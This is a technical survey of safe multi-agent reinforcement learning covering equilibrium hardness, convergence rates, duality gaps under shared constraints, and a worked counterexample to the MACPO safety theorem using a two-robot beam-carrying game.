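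The proof starts from a known hard problem, finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player payoff table, which is as hard as any problem in PPAD. Foster and colleagues convert such a table into a Markov game of similar size, in which any short list of policies with low regret would yield an approximate equilibrium of the table. A fast algorithm for finding such a list would therefore solve the original problem quickly. The proof does not assume that the agents are independent, so the result also applies to a central program that computes all the policies and knows the rules of the game exactly.

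Foster and colleagues prove that when the rules are unknown, any algorithm needs a number of trial episodes that grows exponentially with the number of agents, however much computing power it has. The proof does not rely on any unproved assumption.

In September 2026, Yorulmaz and colleagues extended the computational barrier to discounted games with any fixed discount factor, when high accuracy is required. They also constructed an independent algorithm that works in every such game, but it needs many more episodes when episodes are longer. After T episodes of H steps, its error is of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$ when agents receive full feedback. Halving the error therefore takes about 2.5 times as many episodes for H = 1 and about 1,300 times as many for H = 10. The guarantee again covers the mixture of all policies played, not the last ones.

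*Learning Stationary Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games with Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2022) studies games in which each player has its own state, influenced only by its own actions, and players are linked only through rewards. Even in these games, computing a Nash equilibrium with policies that depend only on the current state remains PPAD-hard.

These hardness results all concern the worst case, and a particular traffic or warehouse problem may be much easier. They are also about equilibria rather than safety. In the corridor, both robots can avoid collisions forever by staying where they are, which doesn't require computing an equilibrium. But the results do mean that designers cannot simply assume independent learners will reach good joint behaviour if they train for long enough.

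### Games with convergence guarantees

For two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the strongest recent result on learning from sampled rewards is Zhang's, from October 2026. The two players learn in one continuous run, and neither sees the other's actions. Zhang measures their distance from equilibrium by the total they could gain if each switched to its best response. The proof shows that, with high probability, this gap shrinks at a rate of about $t^{-1/4}$ in the number of steps t, for the policies actually played. Halving the gap therefore takes about 16 times as many steps. The best earlier rate with a guarantee at every step was slightly slower than $t^{-1/9}$, at which halving the gap takes more than 500 times as many steps.

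The full bound also contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-9/4}$, which is about 32,000 when γ = 0.99. With that discount factor and rewards between 0 and 1, returns are at most 100. For two players with three actions each, guaranteeing a gap of 1 takes more than 10²¹ steps if the bound's omitted constants and logarithms are set to 1. Learning may be much faster than the bound implies, but an engineer could not cite the theorem as evidence about a system trained for a realistic time.

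Zhang's theorem also needs an assumption that conflicts with safety. There must be a finite L such that, whatever fixed policies the players follow, they reach every state from every other state within L steps on average. The players need this to keep learning about all parts of the game. But if one of the states is a crash, every pair of fixed policies eventually leads to a crash, and no invariant safe set exists. The theorem can apply to a system with a hard constraint only if the state space excludes the unsafe states.

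*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) extends last-iterate convergence to networks of many agents whose rewards come from separate interactions with their neighbours and sum to zero across the network. Few robot teams have zero-sum rewards, however. The paper also points to lower bounds suggesting that fast convergence of the current policies depends on special structure in the game and the algorithm.

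Cooperative teams fit better into the class of Markov potential games. These games have a single function Φ of all the policies such that, whenever any agent i alone changes its policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′, its return Vᵢ changes by the same amount as Φ.

$$V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

If all agents receive the same reward, their common return can serve as Φ. The agents are then all trying to increase the same quantity, so they have no conflicting goals that would make their policies cycle.

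*High-Probability Nash Regret* reviews others' convergence results for these games. With exact gradients, independent policy gradient comes within ε of a Nash equilibrium after on the order of 1/ε² iterations, so halving ε takes four times as many. One method that estimates gradients from play needs on the order of 1/ε⁵ samples, so halving ε takes 32 times as many. With natural policy gradient and a constant learning rate, the current policies also converge, but the proof gives no convergence rate.

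Etesami calls the class very restrictive and says it can be hard even to show that a potential function exists. If two delivery companies fly their own drones through the same airspace, for example, they have no common return to serve as the potential function, and there may be no other. Etesami's alternative covers players who have separate states and whose rewards satisfy a condition called social concavity. It guarantees an approximate Nash equilibrium in polynomial time, but the guarantee applies to the players' average policies.

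### Randomness in training

Even in a game where learning with exact gradients converges, agents have to estimate those gradients from samples, and the estimates usually get noisier as the number of agents grows. In a simple game adapted from Lowe and colleagues, N agents each choose between two actions, and all of them receive a reward of 1 if everyone picks the first action and 0 otherwise. If they start by choosing at random, only 0.5ᴺ of the trials produce a nonzero reward, which is one in 1,024 for ten agents.

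Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, calculate how much noise the other agents add. They compare a gradient estimate that uses a central critic with one that uses a critic of the agent's own actions only, and assume that both critics are exact. The central critic's estimate has extra variance of at most

$$(n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

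Here ε is the most that any single agent's action can change the expected return, relative to that agent's average behaviour, and Bᵢ limits how sensitive agent i's policy is to its parameters. The bound is proportional to the number of other agents, so going from 10 agents to 100 makes it 11 times as large. It also grows with the square of ε. If one agent's mistake can cause a crash, ε is roughly the size of the crash penalty, so doubling the penalty roughly quadruples the bound.

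The central critic keeps the learning target stable when policies change, but it also passes on the randomness of every teammate's choices. Subtracting a suitable baseline reduces this noise. An algorithm called COMA compares each action with the agent's average action while the others' actions stay fixed, and Kuba and colleagues prove that this removes the factor n − 1 from the bound. They also derive the baseline with the least variance, which lowers the variance by about a third, from 1,015 to 673, in a small numerical example where a rarely chosen action is worth far more than the others.

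Because of this randomness, training the same algorithm twice on the same task can produce very different teams. Yu and colleagues trained each algorithm six times on battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, with a different random seed each time. The table gives the median win rate in per cent, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

| Map | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3m | 100.0 (0.0) | 100.0 (0.0) |
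| 5m vs 6m | 89.1 (2.5) | 87.5 (2.3) |
| 6h vs 8z | 88.3 (3.7) | 84.4 (33.3) |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 84.4 (34.0) | 82.8 (19.1) |

The seed hardly matters on the easier maps. But on the last map, the six MAPPO runs had a median of 84.4 and a standard deviation of 34, so at least one must have ended far below the others. The two worst runs could fail completely without changing the median. A safety test on one trained team is therefore evidence about that team only, and an engineer who retrains with the same code and a new seed has to repeat the test.

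Agents also act randomly on purpose, because they can't discover better actions without trying them. If each of ten agents explores in 5% of its steps, the chance that at least one of them makes a random move is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

at every step. For 100 agents it is above 99%. A team of ten that wanted to keep this figure at 5% would have to let each agent explore in only about 0.5% of its steps, and each agent would then collect experience of alternative actions ten times more slowly. Most random moves do no harm, but in a tight formation a single one can be enough for a collision.

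Engineers can switch off deliberate exploration after training, but policy-gradient methods usually learn policies that are random by design. When the list of actions is finite, the network's final layer is usually a softmax, which gives every action a positive probability. Such a policy can't satisfy a hard constraint in any state where some action is unsafe, even if training converges perfectly. Zhang's algorithm also keeps a minimum probability for every action, which falls towards zero during learning but never reaches it.

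### Equilibria that are unsafe

Two drivers meet at a crossing and play the same game as the two robots at the free cell, with C = 1. A driver who goes alone gains 1, a driver who waits gains 0, and if both go, each loses 1. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always waits, so they never collide. In the third, each goes with probability q = 1/(1 + C) = 1/2, and they collide a quarter of the time. A designer who knows only that an algorithm converges to a Nash equilibrium cannot tell which of the three to expect.

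In this game, the drivers' starting policies determine which equilibrium gradient learning reaches. If the drivers go with probabilities p and q, the first driver's expected gain is p(1 − 2q), so its gradient is 1 − 2q, and by symmetry the second driver's is 1 − 2p. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1, the difference p − q grows by 20% per step, while p + q moves towards 1. Drivers who start at 0.505 and 0.495 reach a safe equilibrium after about 26 steps, though they collide often on the way. Drivers who start with identical policies keep identical policies and converge to the unsafe equilibrium.

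Identical policies are common in practice. Yu and colleagues let interchangeable agents share one network because it makes learning more efficient. If both drivers run the same policy, see the same thing and maximise their total reward, they do best by going with probability one quarter. They then collide in one attempt out of 16, and further training can't improve the policy because it is already the best one they can share.

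A traffic light solves the problem by showing green to one driver and red to the other. If it picks the driver at random, each goes half the time and they never collide. This arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium. If the light fails and each driver independently keeps going half the time, the collision rate returns to one in four. Under decentralised execution, the agents need something in their own observations to replace the light, such as which of them arrived first or which is on the right.

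## Can a price on violations enforce a constraint that agents share?

The penalties in the earlier sections had a fixed weight, which the designer had to guess. In the Lagrangian method, the designer instead sets a limit on the expected cost, and an algorithm adjusts the weight, which acts as a price on violations. It raises the price while the agents exceed the limit and lowers it while they stay below. With a single agent, the right price gives the same value as the best policy within the limit. With several agents that randomise independently, there may be no price that makes these two values equal. The smallest gap between them then equals what the team could gain from a shared signal, such as the traffic light at the crossing.

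### From a limit to a price

A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with one or more costs, each with its own limit. Write V(π) for the expected return of a policy π, C(π) for its expected total cost and d for the limit. With one cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi V(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

A policy is feasible if it respects the limit. In a constrained Markov game with a coupled constraint, C depends on all the agents' policies. According to *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (Feng, Dorothy and Fu, 2025), Altman and Shwartz introduced these games in 2000 and gave sufficient conditions for an equilibrium to exist.

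With coupled constraints, the usual target is a generalised Nash equilibrium, a feasible joint policy from which no agent can raise its own return by switching to another policy that keeps the team feasible. Each agent's options therefore depend on the other agents' policies. If a team of ten robots is limited to 0.05 collisions per run and nine of them already account for 0.04, the tenth can choose only policies that add at most 0.01.

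The Lagrangian replaces the limit with a price λ ≥ 0:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(d - C(\pi)\big)$$

Each unit of cost above the limit loses the team λ, and each unit of unused budget earns it λ. For a feasible policy the added term is never negative. The highest value of L at any price is therefore at least P\*, the return of the best feasible policy. The dual value D\* is the lowest of these upper bounds:

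$$D^* = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_\pi L(\pi, \lambda) \;\ge\; P^*$$

The duality gap is the difference D\* − P\*. Strong duality means that it is zero.

Primal-dual algorithms search for the best price in a loop:

1. Set λ to zero.
2. Find a policy that maximises the expected return for the reward r − λc.
3. Run this policy and estimate its expected cost C(π).
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)), where η is a small step size.
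5. Go back to step 2.

Step 2 is a learning problem without constraints, so existing algorithms can handle it. MAPPO-Lagrangian, for example, runs such a loop with neural networks. The approach looks especially promising for Markov potential games, as Alatur, He and colleagues (2023) explain in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*. They prove that the feasible joint policy with the highest potential is a generalised Nash equilibrium, and that the game remains a potential game at any fixed price if the full penalty for the shared cost is subtracted from every agent's reward.

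### Why a single agent has no duality gap

The return of a policy is a complicated, non-convex function of its action probabilities. It becomes linear when one describes the policy by how often each state and action occur together:

$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a), \qquad V(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\rho(s,a)$$

The function ρ is the policy's occupation measure, and the expected cost is linear in it too. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, use the fact that the set of occupation measures is convex. For any two policies, there is a third whose occupation measure is the average of theirs, so its return and cost are averages too. The agent therefore maximises a linear function over a convex set with linear limits. The duality gap is zero if the rewards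 are bounded and some policy stays strictly below every limit (Slater's condition).

A zero duality gap means that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value, but a policy that is optimal at the best price can still break the limit. Suppose an agent can either take a risky action, with reward 1 and cost 1, or do nothing, and its expected cost must not exceed ½. At λ = 1 the two options are worth the same, so always taking the risky action maximises the Lagrangian L just as well as taking it half the time, even though it exceeds the limit. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same difficulty for an agent that has to cover two areas. A policy that visits only one area can maximise the Lagrangian and still miss the requirement for the other.

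The result also depends on the agent being able to randomise. With deterministic policies the set of occupation measures is not convex, and *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves a zero duality gap only under a further assumption, roughly that no single state has positive probability. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example showing that even one agent can face a duality gap when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the policy has to meet the limit in the worst case.

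### A game in which no price is right

Alatur and colleagues use a one-step game to show that strong duality can fail for teams. The players could be two robots carrying a beam together, each walking slowly (action 1) or fast (action 2). Both receive the same reward. There is a cost of 1 only when both walk fast, and the expected cost must be at most ½.

| | Robot 2 slow | Robot 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
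| Robot 1 slow | reward 3, cost 0 | reward 2, cost 0 |
| Robot 1 fast | reward 2, cost 0 | reward 4, cost 1 |

Let p and q be the probabilities with which the two robots walk fast. If they randomise independently, the expected reward and cost are

$$V = 3 - p - q + 3pq, \qquad C = pq$$

For a given product pq, the reward is highest when p + q is smallest, which happens at p = q. The team should then either use the full budget, pq = ½, or never walk fast. Using the full budget means p = q = √½ ≈ 0.707 and gives

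$$P^* = 3 - \sqrt{2} + 1.5 \approx 3.09$$

against 3 for two slow robots. (Alatur and colleagues give 3.09 as well, though they print 3 at one point.)

Now put a price on the cost. The Lagrangian is 3 − p − q + 3pq + λ(½ − pq). For fixed λ and q it is a straight line in p, and likewise for q, so a pair of fixed actions always achieves the maximum. Two slow robots are worth 3 + λ/2 and two fast ones 4 − λ/2, while a mixed pair is never best. The larger of the two values is smallest at λ = 1, so

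$$D^* = 3.5, \qquad D^* - P^* = \sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41$$

The best pair is fast and breaks the limit when the price is below 1, and is slow and leaves the budget unused when the price is above 1. At exactly 1 the two pairs tie, so solving the dual problem may return the pair that always incurs the cost. The best feasible policy, with p = q = 0.707, doesn't maximise the Lagrangian at any price.

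If the robots could see the same coin toss, they could both walk slowly on heads and fast on tails. This gives a reward of 3.5, which equals the dual value, at a cost of ½.

| How the robots act | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both always slow | 3 | 0 |
| Both always fast | 4 | 1 |
| Independent, each fast half the time | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| Independent, each fast 70.7% of the time | 3.09 | 0.5 |
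| Shared coin | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The gap therefore equals the extra return the team could get by correlating its actions. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this holds for cooperative teams beyond the example. At a fixed price, the team has an unconstrained problem, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. Agents can follow a deterministic joint policy without correlating their random choices, so allowing correlation doesn't change the dual value. A team that can correlate its actions is in effect a single agent with a large set of joint actions, and for a single agent the gap is zero. The dual value therefore equals the best return the team can get within the constraint when it correlates its actions, and the gap is positive exactly when the team can't get that return without correlation.

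Chen and colleagues also identify where the proof for one agent breaks down. A joint policy consists of independent individual policies only if its occupation measure ν satisfies a set of quadratic equations. In the beam game they reduce to

$$\nu(\text{slow, slow})\;\nu(\text{fast, fast}) = \nu(\text{slow, fast})\;\nu(\text{fast, slow})$$

The two fixed pairs satisfy this equation with zero on both sides. Their average, the shared coin, does not satisfy it, because the left side is ½ · ½ = ¼ and the right side is 0. The set of permitted measures is therefore not convex. Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for problems with such constraints, although the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the safety limits are removed or there is only one agent.

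Even the best feasible policy is not safe in the everyday sense. Both robots walk fast in half of all runs, whether they choose independently at p = q = 0.707 or use the shared coin, so if a cost of 1 meant dropping the beam, they would drop it half the time. With a stricter limit of 0.05, the best independent team always walks slowly, for a reward of 3, and the dual value is 3.05. The gap is only 0.05, but the two pairs still tie at a price of 1, so solving the dual problem may return the fast pair, whose cost is twenty times the limit.

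A designer who cares more about the limit than about the reward can set the price deliberately too high. Suppose some policy stays below the limit by a margin m, and no policy earns more than R above it. If another policy π maximises the Lagrangian, it must do at least as well as the cautious one, so

$$\lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big) \;\le\; R - \lambda m$$

For any price above R/m, the right-hand side is negative, so π is feasible. In the beam game, with two slow robots as the cautious policy, R = 1 and m = ½, so a price above 2 is enough. The team then earns 3 instead of 3.09. The argument covers one constraint at a time and requires the learners to find the true maximum. At λ = 1.5, for example, the slow pair is best, but independent learners could settle on the fast pair. The fast pair is still a Nash equilibrium of the priced game because each robot earns 2.5 there and would earn 2 if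 it slowed down alone.

### Theorems that conflict with the counterexample

Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, state that the duality gap is zero for cooperating agents that each have their own partial view of the environment. A longer companion paper, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023), repeats the theorem and uses it to build a primal-dual learning scheme with central training. Both papers assume that each agent randomises independently of the others, so a shared source of randomness cannot explain the difference from the beam game.

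The beam game is then a counterexample to the theorem, which requires finitely many actions, countably many observations and bounded costs over an infinite horizon. The game meets these conditions if the robots play it once and nothing they do afterwards has a reward or cost. Neither robot observes anything before playing, so they can't correlate their first actions, and the gap is still 0.41.

The proof applies a minimax theorem that requires the Lagrangian to be convex over a convex set of policies. Khan and Subramanian derive the convexity from mixtures of joint policies. But an equal mixture of "both slow" and "both fast" requires the robots to share a coin flip, which their set of policies excludes. Averaging each robot's own probabilities instead gives p = q = ½, with a reward of 2.75 rather than 3.5, the average of the two policies' rewards. The proof would work if all agents could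 draw a common random number before the run and choose their policies based on it.

In practice, a designer can often supply that number. If both robots carry the same list of random numbers and keep count of their runs, they can toss a shared coin without communicating. This closes the gap in the beam game, but it only raises the reward, and the robots still walk fast in half of the runs.

Feng and colleagues claim strong duality for Markov potential games with a shared constraint, under a stronger form of Slater's condition that requires every agent to be able to bring the expected cost below the limit by some fixed margin, whatever the others do. The beam game meets this condition with a margin of ½, since one slow robot is enough to avoid the cost. It is also a potential game, because the robots share their reward. Repeating it with discounting multiplies the rewards, the costs, the limit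 and the gap by the same factor, so the counterexample applies to this claim too.

### Letting one agent learn at a time

Alatur and colleagues avoid the gap with an algorithm called coordinate ascent for constrained Markov potential games (CA-CMPG). While one agent learns, the others keep their policies fixed. The learning agent then faces an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, for which the gap is zero, and a primal-dual method can solve it. Each round has three steps:

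1. Every agent computes a nearly optimal policy for itself, subject to the shared limit and given the current policies of the others.
2. The agents compare how much each would gain, and only the one with the largest gain switches.
3. If no agent would gain more than ε/2, the algorithm stops.

When an agent raises its own return, the potential rises by the same amount. With n agents, H steps per run and rewards between 0 and 1, the potential can rise at most nH above its starting value. Every switch raises it by more than ε/2, so the algorithm stops within 2nH/ε rounds, at a feasible policy from which no agent can gain more than ε. For two agents, six steps and ε = 0.1, the limit is 240 rounds.

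Suppose the robots with the beam start at p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, with a reward of 2.9 and a cost of 0.4. Within the limit, robot 1 could add 0.1 to the reward by raising p to 1, and robot 2 could add 0.175 by raising q to 0.625. Robot 2 switches because its gain is larger. The cost is now exactly ½, neither robot can gain without breaking the limit, and the algorithm stops at a reward of 3.075. If both robots had started slow, the algorithm would have stopped at once with a reward of 3, because walking fast alone lowers the reward. Every pair with pq = ½ is a generalised Nash equilibrium of this game, so the result depends on where the robots start. Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may miss the equilibrium with the highest potential.

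The agents must start from a feasible joint policy and remain feasible in every round. If a solver were allowed to exceed the limit slightly, the algorithm could get stuck at an infeasible policy. With a single constraint, a feasible starting policy is easy to find, because a central program can minimise the cost alone, which has a deterministic solution, and give each agent its part. With several constraints, finding one may be computationally hard. The agents also need to take turns and compare their gains, so they cannot learn independently. Feng and colleagues report that Jordan, Barakat and He removed this need for coordination in 2024 with an independent proximal-policy algorithm.

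When the transition probabilities are unknown, the agents have to estimate returns from samples. Alatur and colleagues prove bounds for two situations, both for a single constraint. With S joint states and Aᵢ actions for agent i, the leading terms, without logarithms, are

$$\frac{n\,S\,H^8 \sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^3 \zeta^2} \quad \text{(simulator)}, \qquad \frac{n\,S^2 H^{10} \sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^5 c^2} \quad \text{(safe exploration)}$$

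The simulator can start from any state and action. Here ζ is the margin below the limit that every agent can secure whatever the others do. The margin c is similar and no larger than ζ, but each agent can secure it when the others follow feasible policies. Halving ε requires 8 times as many samples with a simulator and 32 times as many with safe exploration. The bounds grow with the sum of the agents' action counts rather than their product. For ten agents with five actions each, the sum is 50 and the product is almost 10 million. The number of joint states can still grow exponentially with the number of agents.

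These numbers are large even for toy problems. Two agents on a 4 × 4 grid have 256 joint states. With four actions per agent, six steps, rewards up to 1 and ε = ζ = 0.1, the bound for the simulator is about 7 × 10¹⁴ samples if the omitted constants and logarithms are set to 1.

The bound also requires a positive margin ζ, which is a demanding condition for collision avoidance. In the corridor, blue can't stay safe on its own if orange keeps advancing, so ζ is not positive when the collision budget is small, and the bound doesn't apply.

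The safe-exploration variant uses DOPE, a single-agent method that keeps the expected cost within the limit during learning. It also needs a starting policy with margin c each time an agent learns. Alatur and colleagues tested the basic algorithm, with known transitions, on a 4 × 4 grid where two agents head for the same target and incur a cost of 1 if they collide. With a limit of 0.1, the agents started from a policy without collisions and ended with one under which they collide in about one run in ten. Solving the dual problem directly can instead return a policy under which they collide in every run. In a second test, eight agents with a limit of 0.5 also moved from zero cost to nearly the full limit, because agents that maximise reward will use the collisions the limit allows whenever colliding raises their reward.

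*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) replaces the limit on average cost with a constraint at every state. Its method must first identify an invariant safe set.

### Prices that keep oscillating

When the primal-dual loop runs on the beam game with η = 0.1, it never settles on one pair. The price λ starts at 0, where the best pair is fast and has a cost of 1, so each round raises λ by 0.05. After 20 rounds λ reaches 1, and from then on the loop alternates between the fast pair, which raises λ, and the slow pair, which lowers it. The robots walk fast in 510 of 1,000 rounds, so the average cost is 0.51, close to the limit, but the policy in any one round has a cost of either 0 or 1.

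As with the averages in the previous section, deploying the policies from a random past round works only if both robots use the same round, which reproduces the shared coin. If each robot draws its own round, the cost is roughly 0.25 and the reward is about 2.75, which is less than two slow robots earn.

Chen and colleagues bound the expected violation of a policy drawn at random from the loop's T rounds. Part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but a term of twice the duality gap remains however long the loop runs. They construct one game with a gap of ¾. They also propose an algorithm that works on the policies directly, without prices. Its guarantee also has a leftover term, which disappears only when the value of a joint action splits among the agents in a particular way. Neither method is better in general. In one of their examples, the primal-dual loop always produces an infeasible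 policy while the direct method converges to the optimum, and in another the reverse happens.

Oscillation can also occur without a duality gap, if the policy changes gradually instead of jumping to the optimum. Let the single agent from above take its risky action with probability x. The gradient steps are

$$x' = x + \eta\,(1 - \lambda), \qquad \lambda' = \lambda + \eta\,\big(x - \tfrac12\big)$$

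This is the circling game from the previous section, now centred on x = ½ and λ = 1. These steps therefore spiral outwards, and the extragradient method is again a remedy.

Another remedy is to add small quadratic terms that pull the price towards zero and the policy towards the middle. With η = 0.1 and a weight of 0.1 on these terms, the price and policy spiral inwards, and their distance from the point they approach shrinks by about 0.5% per step. But the added terms also move that point to x ≈ 0.60, above the limit of 0.50, so the designer would have to aim for a lower limit or reduce the weight over time.

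When a problem with two agents has a duality gap, these methods may have no suitable point to converge to. Theorems on last-iterate convergence of primal-dual methods usually concern a saddle point, a policy and a price that are each optimal given the other, which exists only if the gap is zero. In the beam game, at a price of λ = 3 − √2 ≈ 1.59, neither robot gains by changing alone from the best independent policy, p = q = 0.707. But the team gains if both robots walk fast more often, and also if both do so less often. Robots that start near this policy and price and follow the gradient with η = 0.1 spiral away by about 7% per step, and extragradient steps also move them away by about 7%.

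*Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment* makes use of oscillation by giving each agent's policy the current prices as an input, so the team can behave differently as the prices change. An agent with two areas to cover goes to the one with the higher price. If the price then falls for an area that the agent has covered enough and rises for the other, the agent alternates between them. For the robots with the beam, a common price would act as the shared coin, since both would see it cross 1 at the same moment. This approach suits requirements on long-run averages, such as coverage, but later caution does not undo a collision. It also requires all the agents to receive the same prices during operation.

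In larger teams, agents may have to estimate the prices themselves. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) studies a limit in which the agents' estimates agree and compares the best achievable value with the value of the Lagrangian at that limit. The difference reflects the original duality gap, the merely local convergence of the prices, and the error from representing policies with a limited set of parameters. The paper bounds the joint policy's representation error by the sum of the agents' errors, which is 0.1 for ten agents with an error of 0.01 each. Paternain and colleagues prove that an error of ε in a policy changes its occupation measure by at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this combined bound is 10, which is uninformative because two occupation measures can never differ by more than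 2.

*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent its own price, which rises and falls with that agent's collisions. The argument that the average price approaches the dual optimum relies on the individual prices staying close together. It assumes that the agents are interchangeable and that their collision costs are independent. But a collision involves at least two agents, so their costs are correlated. Even if the average price reaches the dual optimum, the policy found there may break the limit, as in the beam game.

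## What do constrained policy-optimisation algorithms guarantee?

In the beam game, the primal-dual loop breaks the limit in about half of its rounds. By contrast, constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced for single agents in 2017, is meant to keep the expected cost of every new policy within the limit. It changes the policy only slightly at each update and predicts the effect on the cost beforehand. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to teams with two algorithms, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which researchers still use as standard baselines.

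Gu and colleagues state a theorem that no update lowers the team's reward or takes its expected costs over their limits. The proof fails for coupled constraints, and the neural-network version that engineers run meets few of the theorem's conditions. In tests from 2026, these algorithms often lowered costs substantially, but on some tasks most runs were still unsafe.

### How the agents update in turn

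The theorem concerns cooperative teams in which all agents share one reward and each agent i has its own costs Cⁱ(s, aⁱ), each with a limit. A cost depends on the state and the agent's own action, but other agents can influence it by changing the state. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light. It may endanger nobody at that moment, but the traffic it causes can soon create hazards for others.

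The algorithm uses the advantage of each action, which is the expected return after taking it minus the current policy's average return from the same state. Suppose both robots in the beam game walk fast half the time, which gives an average reward of 2.75. If both walk fast, the reward is 4, so this joint action has an advantage of 1.25. We can divide this advantage between the robots in sequence. If robot 1 walks fast, the average reward rises from 2.75 to 3, a gain of 0.25. If robot 2 also walks fast, the reward rises from 3 to 4, a gain of 1.

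Agents can therefore update one after another, in random order, with each agent taking into account the new policies of those before it. To compare possible new policies without running them, an agent uses a surrogate, which is the average advantage of the new policy's actions in the states that the old policy visits. The surrogate does not account for the other states that a new policy will visit, but this error is small as long as the two policies are close.

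Gu and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. If a robot raises its probability of walking fast from 50% to 55%, the divergence is about 0.005, and if it raises it from 50% to 60%, the divergence is about 0.020. Doubling a small change roughly quadruples the divergence.

The central inequality bounds agent i's expected cost after all agents have moved from their old policies π to new ones π̄:

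$$J_C^i(\bar\pi) \le J_C^i(\pi) + L_C^i(\bar\pi^i) + \nu_i \sum_{h=1}^{n} D_{\max}(\pi^h, \bar\pi^h), \qquad \nu_i = \frac{4\gamma \max |A_C^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $J_C^i$ is the expected total cost, $L_C^i$ the surrogate cost, $A_C^i$ the cost advantage, and $D_{\max}$ the largest divergence in any state. Each agent picks the policy that maximises the surrogate reward minus a similar divergence penalty. It may choose only policies that keep the right-hand side within its own limits, and its step must be small enough that, by the same inequality, the other agents' costs stay within their limits.

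According to the theorem, a team that starts within all its limits and updates in this way never exceeds them, and its expected reward never falls. The theorem does not guarantee that the reward reaches the best feasible value. In the beam game, two slow robots again stay at a reward of 3.

### Why the proof fails for coupled constraints

In the inequality, the surrogate $L_C^i$ includes the effect of agent i's own new policy on its cost, while changes to the other agents' policies enter only through the divergences, which are proportional to the square of the change when it is small. But when agents share a constraint, a teammate's small change usually affects the cost in direct proportion, and for small enough changes this effect is larger than the squared term.

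The beam game meets the theorem's conditions after a small change. The robots choose their speeds and receive their reward as before. If both walk fast, the beam falls, and one step later each robot incurs a cost of 1 for being in a state with a fallen beam. The cost now depends only on the state. With a discount factor of 0.5, the expected cost is 0.5pq, or 0.125 when both robots walk fast half the time. Each robot's cost limit is 0.130.

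For these numbers, the weight on divergence is 10 for the reward and 1 for the cost. If robot 1 raises p by ε, its surrogate reward rises by 0.5ε and the penalty is about 10 × 2ε², so the best ε is 0.0125. Robot 2 takes robot 1's new policy into account, gains slightly more per unit increase in q, and raises q by 0.0134.

| | p | q | Highest cost according to the inequality | True expected cost |
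|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1250 | 0.1250 |
| After robot 1's update | 0.5125 | 0.5 | 0.1284 | 0.1281 |
| After robot 2's update | 0.5125 | 0.5134 | 0.1290 | 0.1316 |

Both updates satisfy every condition of the algorithm, but the team still exceeds its cost limit. Robot 1 adds about 0.0031 to the cost and robot 2 adds about 0.0034. Each robot's calculation accounts for its own increase but almost none of the other's.

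Gu and colleagues make the mistake in their proof when they apply a single-agent theorem to the whole team. That theorem requires the cost advantage of the joint action, but they use the advantage of agent i's own action. The two are equal if teammates cannot affect agent i's costs, as with a limit on the load of its own motor. Their own theorem therefore holds for individual constraints of this kind, but it does not cover keeping robots apart.

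A natural fix is to divide the cost among the agents in sequence, as the algorithm already does with the reward. Robot 2's update would then start from the true cost of 0.1281, with only 0.0019 of the budget left. IsCPO, a 2023 method that *SafeDiSTL* discusses as related work, similarly passes information between agents so that later updates account for the effect of earlier ones on the shared constraint.

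### From the theorem to MACPO

The algorithm in the theorem needs the exact advantage of every action in every state, which is impossible to compute for a robot with continuous joint angles. MACPO replaces it with an approximation that uses neural networks and sampled runs. One round of training has these steps:

1. The agents run their current policies, and critic networks estimate the advantages for reward and cost from the samples.
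2. The program draws a random order for the agents.
3. For the next agent in the order, it computes the gradient g of the surrogate reward, the gradient b of the surrogate cost, and a matrix H that describes how quickly the average divergence grows as the network's parameters change.
4. It looks for the parameter change x that solves

$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad (J_C - c) + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\, x^\top H x \le \delta$$

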